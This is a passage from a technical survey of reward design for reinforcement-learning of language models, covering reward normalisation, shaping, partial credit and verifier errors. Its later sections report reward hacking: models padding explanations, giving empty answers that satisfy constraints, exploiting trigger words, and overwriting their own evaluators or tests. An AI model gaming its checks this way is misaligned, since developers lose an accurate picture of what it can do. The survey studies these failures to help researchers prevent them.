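GDPO beat GRPO by up to 6.3 points on this test, but neither method made any of the models more accurate than it was before training. GDPO shortened the answers drastically while losing less accuracy than GRPO. For the smallest model, GDPO also beat GRPO on all four other tests, but the results for the two larger models were mixed.

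The same experiments show that changing a reward's nominal weight can have little effect. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of overlong AIME answers moved by less than half a point with GRPO and by at most 1.3 points with GDPO. It clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learned to do that first at almost any weight.

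Giving the length reward only for correct answers (a correctness gate) had a larger effect. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of answers were too long. With GRPO, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of answers were too long. Changing the weight of the gated reward then changed answer length predictably.

### Evidence against separate normalisation

Verma tried a similar idea on the Wikipedia search agent, using a separate design with the same initials, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization. It normalised word overlap and the four parts of the behaviour score separately. None of the four variants beat the ordinary sum with its smooth correctness gate. The first did no better, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory after about 213 steps without learning anything, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

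Verma concludes that the secondary signals diluted correctness, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. In a plain sum, word overlap can dominate because it runs from 0 to 1 while the other terms are small. Separate normalisation gives every component that varies the same spread, so with equal weights correctness would be just one of five equally influential components.

Verma also attributes contradictory updates to correlation between the components. But rewards that rise and fall together reinforce each other when added, so the conflict has to come from the penalties. An agent that searches more may find a better answer and ground it better, but it also receives a larger penalty for searching.

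NVIDIA's experiments compared GDPO with plain GRPO, using two or three rewards and mostly tasks without repeated searches. Verma's agent instead had five related rewards over several turns, and the gate already tied good behaviour to correct answers, so separate normalisation had less to fix. The baseline also used another technique to keep the agent exploring. At least one of the four failures was partly a hardware problem, so together they are weaker evidence than four failures would otherwise be. They do show that separate normalisation can't be assumed to help when one component matters far more than the rest.

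A second criticism, made by He, Bi and colleagues (2026) in *SAW*, is that GDPO inflates whatever variation remains in rewards the model has nearly mastered. In their four-rollout example, random differences of 0.05 in a nearly perfect score become advantages of 1.41, close to the 1.73 from a real improvement in the other reward, and the wrong rollout ranks highest. They also repeated the *ToolRL* comparison on a newer version of the leaderboard. GDPO beat GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 33.8% to 32.6%, but lost with the 3-billion one, 35.6% to 36.3%. In image captioning, however, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found in *BalCapRL* that normalising three continuous scores separately worked better than using GRPO on their sum.

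### Correcting for correlated components

Rewards for code are often strongly correlated, since a program can't pass its tests unless it compiles and runs. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the ordinary sum of rewards but change what GRPO divides by. For two components with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the two denominators are

GRPO: √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

CorrGRPO: √(1 + 1 + 2ρ)

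A positive correlation between reward components increases the denominator in both GRPO and CorrGRPO, which makes the update smaller. In GRPO, however, a component with a large spread can determine nearly the whole denominator. CorrGRPO counts each component equally in the denominator and leaves out any component that doesn't vary within the group.

In the group of eight wrong answers, only format varies, so CorrGRPO divides by 1. The advantages are +0.05 and −0.05, so the format bonus can no longer produce a full-size update by itself. In the group with one right answer, the correlation between format and correctness is about 0.38 and the denominator is about 1.66. The right answer gets an advantage of about +0.50, and the well-formatted wrong answers get about −0.04.

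Within a group, CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive number. This changes how much the group counts relative to other groups and to the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. It doesn't change which answers the update favours, so it can't repair a reward that ranks answers wrongly.

Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on programming problems with seven reward components. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% over four benchmarks with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO, compared with 47.6% before training. CorrGRPO had the best average at every size, but its lead over GRPO was only 0.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For tool use, they compared it only with GRPO. All three models made more completely correct calls, but only one to three more on a test set of 80 examples. Gains on API-Bank were 1.1 to 3.9 points.

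### Published weights

Developers have chosen quite different weights for format. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that reasons about images, gives 0.8 to accuracy and 0.2 to format, values that the developers set empirically. The last column of the table applies the inequality from the start of this section to a group in which half of the answers are wrong but well-formatted. It gives the share of right answers below which GRPO still reinforces those wrong answers.

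| Work | Format : correctness | Reward for a well-formatted wrong answer, as a share of the maximum | Reinforced if right answers are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 0.1 : 0.9 | 10% | 5% |
| *Skywork-R1V3* | 0.2 : 0.8 | 20% | 10% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (for R1-Zero) | 1 : 1 | 50% | 25% |

Skywork sampled 32 answers per prompt, so under this assumption training would make well-formatted wrong answers more likely when a group had up to three right answers. This may have been rare in practice, because the developers had already trained the model on worked examples of the format, so few answers would have missed the bonus.

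Hu and colleagues' code reward divides its weight among more components. Format, valid syntax and successful compilation earn 0.05 each, running without an error earns 0.25, and passing every test earns 0.60. Similarity to a reference program adds up to 0.30, and speed adds up to 0.20 for correct programs only. A wrong program can earn as much as 0.70 if it runs without an error and closely resembles the reference, while any correct program earns at least 1.0. The format weight is tiny, but similarity scores will usually vary within a group of failed programs, and under GRPO that variation can produce a full-size update.

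Changing the weight on correctness may have less effect than a developer expects. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) raised it from 1.0 to 2.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model learning to program. Pass@1 rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks, and pass@5 fell on two of them. One possible reason for such small changes is that doubling the weight leaves every GRPO advantage the same in a group where only correctness varies.

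### Weights that change during training

Under GRPO, starting with a generous format bonus and reducing it as the model improves has much less effect than one might expect, because in a group with no right answers, the update changes only when the bonus is removed completely. Wang gradually reduced the prediction reward, and the run still collapsed. The only schedule that avoided collapse withdrew the reward during the early phase, while the agent was still improving.

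When several rewards vary within a group, changing their weights does affect the update, but not always as intended. *APEX* (2026), on image generation, warns that changing weights before normalisation also changes the spread of the total reward, which can rescale the update from one step to the next.

Applying the schedule after normalisation avoids both problems. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this with GDPO, gradually raising the weight of a reward that is based on a graph of facts. *What to Edit Next* (2026) normalises five rewards separately and adjusts only the length and diversity weights, according to the latest batch's scores on those two rewards.

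SAW sets all the weights automatically, in proportion to each component's *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean) over the whole batch. If a reward is either 0 or 1 and a share p of answers earn the 1, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). If 95% of answers are well-formatted and 20% are right, format gets a weight of about 0.10 and correctness 0.90. If only 5% are well-formatted, format gets about 0.69. Format's weight therefore falls as the model learns the format, without a preset schedule.

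A fixed schedule for changing reward weights could easily emphasize the rewards in the wrong order. In He, Bi and colleagues' tool-use run, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward hardly moved until then. A schedule that reduced the format bonus early would have weakened it just as the model was starting to learn from it.

SAW improved all four combinations of model and algorithm in that experiment. The largest gain was for GDPO with the 3-billion-parameter model, which rose from 35.6% to 36.6%, moving from slightly behind plain GRPO to slightly ahead. The same model gained less than 0.1 percentage points with GRPO.

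## Whether shaping changes what the model learns

Weights and normalisation determine how strongly each part of a reward affects a single update. *Reward shaping*, which is any change to a reward meant to make a task easier to learn, can affect the outcome of a whole run in two ways. It can change which policy earns the most reward. It can also change which policy training reaches, because training moves the model in small steps from its starting point. A bonus that leaves the highest-reward policy unchanged can therefore still lead training to a worse one.

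### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Reinforcement learning agents were exploiting shaping bonuses long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. A bonus that looked reasonable led the agent to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. A lecture at Brown University (2024) describes a football robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball. The robot can earn more by touching the ball many times than by scoring, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never shoots.

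Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures like these to the form of the bonus. Their remedy starts with a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres and γ is 1, riding ten metres closer earns 10 and riding ten metres away costs 10. A full loop earns nothing.

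The proof takes one line. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and γ is normally 1. If an answer passes through states s₀, s₁, … , s_T, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels out. If the potential at the end of an answer is always 0, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every policy's expected reward on that prompt moves by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same cancellation works after discounting when γ is below 1. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus changes the best policy in at least some environments, so a developer who knows nothing about the environment can't rely on such a bonus to preserve the best policy.

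### What is left over a whole answer

The guarantee has a drawback for GRPO. Suppose the model writes two wrong three-step solutions to the same problem, and the potential is a rough estimate of how promising the work looks.

| | Promising, then wrong | Wrong from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Potential at the prompt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| After step 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| At the end | 0 | 0 |
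| Bonuses for the three steps | +0.3, +0.3, −0.8 | −0.1, 0, −0.1 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The first solution receives more reward in its earlier steps but loses all of it in the last step. Ordinary GRPO gives each rollout one reward, so both solutions get −0.2, and subtracting the group's mean leaves zero. A zero-variance group therefore still has zero variance after shaping, whatever potential the developer picks. If the group also contains a right answer, subtracting the mean removes the bonus in the same way, and the advantages are the same as with the binary reward.

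A developer could leave out the final −0.8 and let the first solution keep its 0.6. This separates the two failures only because it gives ordinary partial credit for the final state, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Format bonuses and pass rates aren't potential-based either, because they depend on the finished answer. They can still leave the best policy unchanged. Under *Magistral*'s rule, no response scores higher than a right answer in the right layout. But such a bonus changes how the lower-scoring responses rank against each other, and a model that can't yet produce the best response learns from that ranking. In the earlier example of a model that could guess or use tools, a large format bonus made guessing the better of the two strategies, although answering correctly every time would still have earned the highest reward.

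### Credit for single steps

Potential-based shaping can affect learning only if training credits the steps of an answer separately. The two common ways of doing this treat the bonus very differently.

One is to credit each step only with its own bonus. For the promising solution in the table, training would then reinforce the first two steps and discourage the third, where the solution went wrong. This provides real information even though no solution in the group succeeded. But the model now learns to raise the potential at each step, so the result is only as good as the potential. The step scores that failed on the star graphs were also changes in potential from one step to the next, with the measured success rate as the potential.

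The other way is to credit each step with all the rewards from that step to the end. The bonuses among them add up to minus the potential just before the step. For the third step of the promising solution, that sum is −0.8. The sum doesn't depend on what the step contains, so it works like the baseline from PPO's second network. It can make updates less noisy, but it doesn't change their average direction.

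*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why shaping helped older algorithms. Many of them store a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based bonuses produces the same updates as leaving them out and starting the Q-values at the potential. Shaping therefore helps by giving the estimates a head start. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it can't benefit in this way.

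Even where the method applies, the gain in speed can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based bonuses than with ordinary ones. The potential-based bonuses were much less sensitive to their weights, though, which could save developers some tuning.

### Rewarding an improvement

*Satori-SWE*, the bug-fixing model from the comparison of similarity scores with a learned reward model, uses the potential idea across whole attempts. The model writes a patch, sees its earlier patches, and writes a better one, for several rounds. Rewarding only the last round would be sparse, and each training example would require a full sequence of rounds. Zeng, Shen and colleagues therefore took the reward model's score as the potential and rewarded each round by the change:

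r_t = score of the new patch − score of the previous patch

Over all rounds, this adds up to the last score minus the first. The final potential isn't zero here, and it shouldn't be, because the goal of training is a high final score.

Zeng, Shen and colleagues then trained one round at a time. This avoids long sequences, but it also removes most of the effect of rewarding the difference in score. The earlier patches are part of the prompt, so their score is the same for every new patch the model writes in response, and GRPO would cancel it when subtracting the mean. They used REINFORCE++, which normally compares rewards across the whole batch. Subtracting the earlier score matters there because it keeps the model from getting credit for good patches already in the prompt.

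The reward they actually used added the new patch's score a second time, because that made training more stable. It also had a format term that combined syntax checks with similarity to the developer's patch. The theorem about potentials doesn't cover the format term.

The team also proved that the score never falls from one round to the next, but the proof assumes a policy that always writes the best-scoring patch available. In the experiments, before reinforcement learning, the model needed the reward model to choose which patches to revise for the average score to rise from round to round. After reinforcement learning, the average rose without that selection. The final system fixed 41.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with 50 patches per issue, about what SWE-RL reached with 500. Without a matching run that rewarded the plain score, it is hard to say how much of these results came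 from rewarding the change in score.

### Process rewards that cannot outbid the answer

Scores for individual steps add up, which creates a risk that whole-answer rewards don't have. If a process reward model gives +1 for every good step and a right answer earns another 1, a wrong answer with seven good steps earns 7, while a right one with three earns only 4. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two shaping methods to prevent this.

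The simpler one, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the average step score of an answer from each of its steps. If three steps score +1, +1 and −1, the average is 1/3 and the new scores are +2/3, +2/3 and −4/3. The new scores add up to zero, so the answer's total reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of its length. The weak third step still has the lowest score. But if the steps are all good or all bad, each one gets zero.

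The second method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), interferes less. It lowers a wrong answer's score only if that score would otherwise match or exceed the best right answer's, and raises a right answer's score if it would otherwise fall below the best.

Forbes and colleagues checked both on VersaPRM, a collection of about 84,000 answers to 5,750 questions, in which each line of reasoning is labeled +1 or −1. They compared each answer's total reward with the highest total for the same question. In the table, Delta is an earlier correction by another team, and the figures are shares of all answers.

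| Step scores | Right answers below the highest total | Wrong answers with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8% | 3.2% |
| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

Much of the 44.8% may be harmless. Two right answers with five and eight good lines earn 6 and 9, so the shorter one counts as below the top even though the only fault is a preference for length. The 3.2% is the better measure of the danger. The zeros for GRM follow from its arithmetic, and Forbes and colleagues didn't train a model. The table therefore shows that the incentive to write long, plausible, wrong answers exists and that the two methods remove it, but not how often a model would act on that incentive or whether the corrected step scores help it learn.

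The two methods also differ in whether wrong answers can have different totals. GRM gives every wrong answer the same total, so a whole-answer method such as GRPO would get no training signal from a group of only wrong answers. ADOPS, as its formula stands, protects only the top of the ranking, so low-scoring wrong answers can keep different totals, and those differences can influence training.

### Format bonuses on problems the model can't solve

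What happens below the top matters most on hard prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derived how a binary reward changes the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. On a given prompt, the average update is

P × (pull towards reasoning that ends in a right answer)

where P is the model's current accuracy on that prompt.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues extend the analysis to format rewards. Rewards add up, so a separate bonus b for the right layout contributes a second term. If P_f is the share of answers in that layout, the update becomes

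P × (pull towards reasoning that ends in a right answer) + b × P_f × (pull towards reasoning that ends in the right layout)

With a bonus of 0.1 and half of the answers in the right format, the format term's weight is 0.05. The correctness term has twelve times that weight on a prompt that the model solves 60% of the time, and a fifth of that weight on a prompt that it solves 1% of the time. On a prompt that the model never solves, only the format term contributes. GRPO divides both terms by the same standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same.

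The second pull acts on the reasoning as well as the tags. It favours reasoning that tends to end in a well-formatted answer, which may just be short reasoning, with fewer chances to make a mistake. That would be consistent with the video model that stopped requesting frames and the search agent that wrote thin summaries. The same weights produce the model's reasoning on every prompt, so a habit learned on impossible problems can carry over to problems the model could solve.

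The weights alone don't determine the size of the update, because the pull towards the layout disappears once every answer complies. The same caution applies to Zhou, Liu and colleagues' main conclusion, that GRPO favours easy questions. Their weight for GRPO is √(P/(1 − P)), which is 0.1 at an accuracy of 1% and 3 at 90%. But on a question that the model nearly always solves, most of its reasoning already leads to a right answer, so the pull is weak. In the simplest case, where each attempt is just right or wrong, the weight times the pull is √(P(1 − P)), which is largest at 50% and the same at 1% as at 99%.

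### How half-right answers attract training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied the second question directly. They asked which answers gain probability when training follows a given reward. A model computes the probability of each answer from a number called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest version of their analysis, the logit of an answer grows at the rate

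probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

The first factor is how often the model produces the answer, because it learns from an answer only when it produces it. The second is the advantage. A common answer with a modest advantage can therefore become more likely much faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 89.9% of the time, a half-right one 10% of the time and a right one 0.1% of the time. If these answers earn rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, the average reward is 0.051.

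| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Growth of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.899 | 0 | −0.051 | −0.0458 |
| Half-right | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.449 | +0.0449 |
| Right | 0.001 | 1 | +0.949 | +0.00095 |

The half-right answer's logit grows about 47 times faster than the right one's, although the right answer earns twice as much.

Under the same equation, the right answer also gains probability at first, because the wrong one is losing it so quickly. The right answer reaches about 0.17% when the half-right answer reaches 50%. After that, the half-right answer grows at the expense of both others. By the time it reaches 99%, the right answer has fallen to about 0.035%, a third of its starting probability. Partial credit doesn't change which policy is best, and the right answer eventually becomes the most likely because it has the highest reward, but this takes about 50 times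 as long as it would with a binary reward.

Lowering the partial credit helps in this calculation but helps much less under GRPO, where a single half-right answer among seven wrong ones gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer would. The next table gives the ratio between the two logits' growth at the start, first for the equation above and then for the average GRPO update with groups of eight.

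| Credit for a half-right answer | Equation | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47 | about 85 |
| 0.1 | 9 | about 80 |

There is also a strong argument for partial credit. The equation assumes that every answer, however rare, contributes to every update in proportion to its probability, but in practice the model learns only from the answers it samples. With a binary reward, only about 0.8% of groups of eight would contain a right answer, and the model would learn nothing from the rest. With partial credit, 57% of groups would contain an answer that scores higher than a wrong one. The binary reward favors the right answers, but a developer may run out of computing power before the model has sampled enough of them.

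### What the theorem assumes

Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They compared the time to reach a good policy under two rewards, one that gives a mediocre answer its proper middling score and one that scores it as low as the worst answer. If the best answer starts with probability p, the time is at least of order p^(−14/13) with the middling score and at most of order 1/p without it. These exponents are close, so the proven gap grows slowly as p shrinks. When p is one in a million, the extra factor is only about 3, ignoring constants. However, this is a lower bound, and the actual delay can be far longer, as in the three-answer example.

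The theorem also differs from that example in requiring the mediocre answer to start with most of the probability and the bad answers with little. In a small simulation with five possible answers, Shang and colleagues gave the best one a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5% to 15%, and the mediocre one a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50%. The model first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there, for longer when the best answer's starting probability was lower. When they cut the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the model went straight to the best one. They saw the same pattern when they replaced exact updates with sampled ones.

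The mathematics covers only a single prompt, a very simple model instead of a neural network, and exact updates without sampling. The main theorem also assumes that making one answer more likely has no direct effect on the logits of the others. This assumption doesn't hold for a language model, because a half-right solution and a right one may share most of their steps.

Shang and colleagues worked out what happens without this last assumption. If reinforcing the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely, the detour needn't cause a delay, and when the two are extremely similar, the model may even need partial credit to reach the best answer. If reinforcing the mediocre answer makes the best one less likely, the delay grows, and the model may never get there. Credit for a program with one wrong comparison sign probably has the first effect, and credit for a program that always prints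 the same word probably has the second. A pass rate rewards both kinds of program, which may be why the updates from partly correct programs largely cancelled out in the experiments on programming.

### Two constraints at once

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on language models by adding the same two constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. In one set, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, which is much harder. In another set, the response had to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model met these two constraints about equally often at the start of training.

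They trained Qwen3-1.7B on each set with GRPO, using either partial credit or a binary reward. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the binary reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. With the uneven pair, partial credit taught the model only the easy constraint, while the binary reward could teach it both. With the even pair, both rewards worked. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern with other constraints.

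Once almost every response starts with a verb, partial credit gives rewards of 0.5 or 1. GRPO turns these into the same advantages as 0 and 1, so partial credit is then equivalent to all-or-nothing reward. If partial credit still fails, the harm must have occurred earlier, while the model was learning the easy constraint. This matches the three-answer example, in which the right answer becomes rarer as the half-right one becomes dominant.

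With the uneven pair, the binary reward taught the model both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, while the alternative reward predictably taught half of the task. The binary reward's outcome depended on whether the model happened to produce enough fully correct responses, and it varied even between runs with the same random seed. These runs used 96 responses per prompt. If 0.1% of responses were correct, a group of that size would contain a correct one about 9% of the time, over ten times as often as a group of eight. The binary reward should therefore fail more often with smaller groups.

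A developer can't use the starting success rates alone to predict which reward will work better. For some other pairs, one constraint was also much easier at first, but the model learned both quickly with partial credit. In one of these cases, the binary reward failed. The researchers tried several pairs and reported ones that showed typical behaviour, so the results don't show how common each outcome is.

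A compromise is to begin with partial credit and switch to a binary reward later. In a study by Sun and colleagues, cited by Shang and colleagues, this worked better than using a binary reward throughout for a model that almost never succeeded at first. When the partial credit was a program's test pass rate, the same switch brought no lasting benefit, but that model could already solve many of its problems.

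The three-answer example suggests that the timing of the switch matters a lot. With exact updates, compared with using the binary reward from the start, switching when the half-right answer reaches 50% probability would cut the time to a mostly right model by about a quarter, while waiting until it reaches 99% would almost triple that time. The later switch would look safer on a training chart, because the average reward would be about 0.5 by then, compared with about 0.25 at the earlier switch.

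## When the score rises and the goal does not

A model that keeps giving partly correct answers may still learn to give fully correct ones later. *Over-optimisation* is worse, because training raises the proxy reward while progress on the intended goal stalls or reverses. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the model gains reward by exploiting a gap between the proxy reward and the goal. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat, since training updates reinforce whatever scored well.

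The argument that shaped rewards invite over-optimisation needs four premises:

1. Some answers score well without serving the goal.
2. The model produces such answers often enough for training to reinforce them.
3. These answers pay at least as well as honest attempts, or the model learns them sooner.
4. Nothing else holds the model back.

A developer who can make any one of these false has blocked the problem, so it matters how often each of them is true.

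### Full marks for an empty answer

Partial credit creates a gap between score and goal by design, because it rewards answers that the developer knows are incomplete. A gap can also arise when the reward leaves something out. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied prompts that add constraints to an ordinary request. A program can check the constraints, and the usual reward is the share of them that the response meets. That reward does not depend on whether the response answers the request.

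In one of their examples, the prompt requires an explanation that includes exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a strong commercial model, explained the subject well without this constraint. With it, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which meets the constraint. Language-model judges gave the first reply 9.33 out of 10 and the second 2.00.

The researchers then used this reward to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in five configurations. On a separate benchmark, the average score for meeting constraints rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the average quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Partial credit didn't cause the drop in quality, because a binary reward for meeting every constraint also wouldn't measure whether an answer addressed the request, and on prompts with a single constraint the two rewards are identical.

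One remedy, CALIF, adds a small bonus for responses that plausibly answer the request. Before training, the original model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request without its constraints. A program computes how probable each response is, per token, as a reply to the request alone. During training, a response whose probability falls between these two values receives an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. Responses below that range keep their ordinary reward. Those above it receive no reward at all, because rewarding probability without a ceiling led the model to repeat phrases.

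With CALIF, quality stayed at 4.59 and the constraint score reached 34.64, so less than half of the gain in constraints remained. Some of the lost gain was presumably worthless, since an answer with no substance can raise the constraint score by containing five numbers.

### Tricks that a model can reach

A gap in a verifier does little harm if the model never finds it or gains nothing from it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, concludes that the type of error affects training more than its frequency. Random errors usually just delay learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it.

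The survey's clearest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who planted errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained on it solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct verifier. When the verifier instead accepted every answer that opened with "Certainly", the model solved 64.3%. But when a trigger, the word that earned the reward, worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. The damage depended on how often the model initially used the trigger, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger brought.

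A trigger that works half the time earns less reward on average than honest attempts that succeed 80% of the time, but much more than attempts that succeed 5% of the time. The same comparison applies to partial credit, as with the model that printed "0" for a reward of 0.2. Models that rarely succeed gain the most from such tricks, and they are also the models that most need partial credit.

A binary reward is also dangerous when the model rarely succeeds. Gupta and Joshi describe models that could overwrite their own evaluator. Their first attempts failed and they went back to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. Partial credit for real progress makes legitimate reward less scarce, so it could lower the risk of this kind of hacking while raising the risk of another kind.

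Many models never find the loophole in their reward, so its existence is poor evidence that a model will learn to exploit it. In another experiment in the survey, only two of eight models learned through reinforcement learning alone to overwrite their tests. Elsewhere, weak programming tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and the amount of wrong code that earned a reward did not grow over 800 steps.

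### Staying close to the starting model

Many developers penalise the model for drifting from a reference copy, which might keep it away from loopholes. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derived a guarantee of this kind in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They use a stricter definition of reward hacking than the one above, counting only cases where the trained model ends up with a lower true reward than the reference model.

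Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference model's behaviour, and let G be the gain in the proxy. Both rewards are in units of their standard deviation. Then

true gain ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

where χ² measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved. It is 0 if nothing has changed. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a χ² of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.2. If χ² is 5, the lower limit is −0.4, and the model may have become worse.

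This protection is weakest against loopholes. If the reference model uses a trick once in a thousand answers and the trained model uses it every time, χ² is 999. A penalty strong enough to prevent this change would also prevent the model from learning a good method that it had rarely used before. In practice the penalty is often weak or missing. Mistral dropped it for *Magistral*, and Yoon and colleagues kept a small one in the runs where answer quality fell.

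### An experiment with a known true reward

Researchers usually infer hacking from a separate test, because they can't compute the true reward of every training answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute it. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it.

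The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can check them all. For each decision, it finds every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that settles the decision on its own but no longer does so if any feature is removed. *Precision* is the share of cited features that belong to such a reason. *Recall* is the share of a reason that the explanation covers, taking the reason it covers best. The true reward is

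F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

minus deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

One of the weakened verifiers measured only *sufficiency*, which is how fully the cited features settle the decision. Suppose a decision has one minimal sufficient reason, made up of three features.

| Features cited | Precision | Recall | True reward | Sufficiency score |
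|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the right three | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Below 1 |
| The right three and five others | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |

Citing nearly everything requires no understanding of the rules, yet it earns full marks and outscores a nearly complete explanation whose true reward is much higher. This is *padding*, and the schema score for database queries and the tool-call gate in *MATCH* are also vulnerable to it.

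The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each of seven kinds of weakened verifier. They logged the true reward throughout but didn't train on it, except in the control runs. The model's true score started at 0.731. The table gives one final score per run. *Selection error* is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half.

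| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only, reasons ignored | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
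| Outdated rules, with one missing | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the model's average proxy score on 96 held-out cases ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, about 0.2 lower than with training on the exact reward. The average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. The recall score also led to this padding, so the problem wasn't limited to one formula.

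The decision-only verifier, which gives a binary reward, failed differently. The model soon stated the right decision in every rollout, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps and its reasons didn't improve.

Random misreading at 15% lowered true reward about as much as padding did. But the noisy verifier's own score also dropped, to 0.515 in one run and 0.346 in the other, which would have alerted a developer. In the padding runs, the reported scores were nearly perfect.

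### Checking a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection error without training a model. For 60 cases, they generated explanations of known quality, including complete, partial and padded ones, and let each verifier score them. They also recorded whether a verifier was *optimistic*, scoring explanations too high on average, or *pessimistic*. They summarise the results as

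damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group varied. Damage is the true score lost relative to the exact reward. The factor β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, perhaps because an optimistic verifier rewards a bad habit that the model can adopt, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good answers.

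The formula underestimates the loss for the decision-only verifier. With s at about 0.5 and u at 13/150, it predicts a loss of 0.08, half of the actual 0.16. The researchers fitted β after these runs had finished, so the runs don't test the formula. When they repeated the experiment with different software, they got factors of 0.565 and 0.175. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same s and u, but the size of the damage differed. Training on sufficiency caused a loss of between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original two.

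The audit is therefore useful for spotting a risky verifier but much less so for estimating the harm. It needs answers of known quality, which are easy to get here but laborious to get for essays or software. It also detects only the tricks its designers thought of. This audit included padded explanations, so a verifier that doesn't check for padding was bound to do badly.

### Hacking a binary verifier

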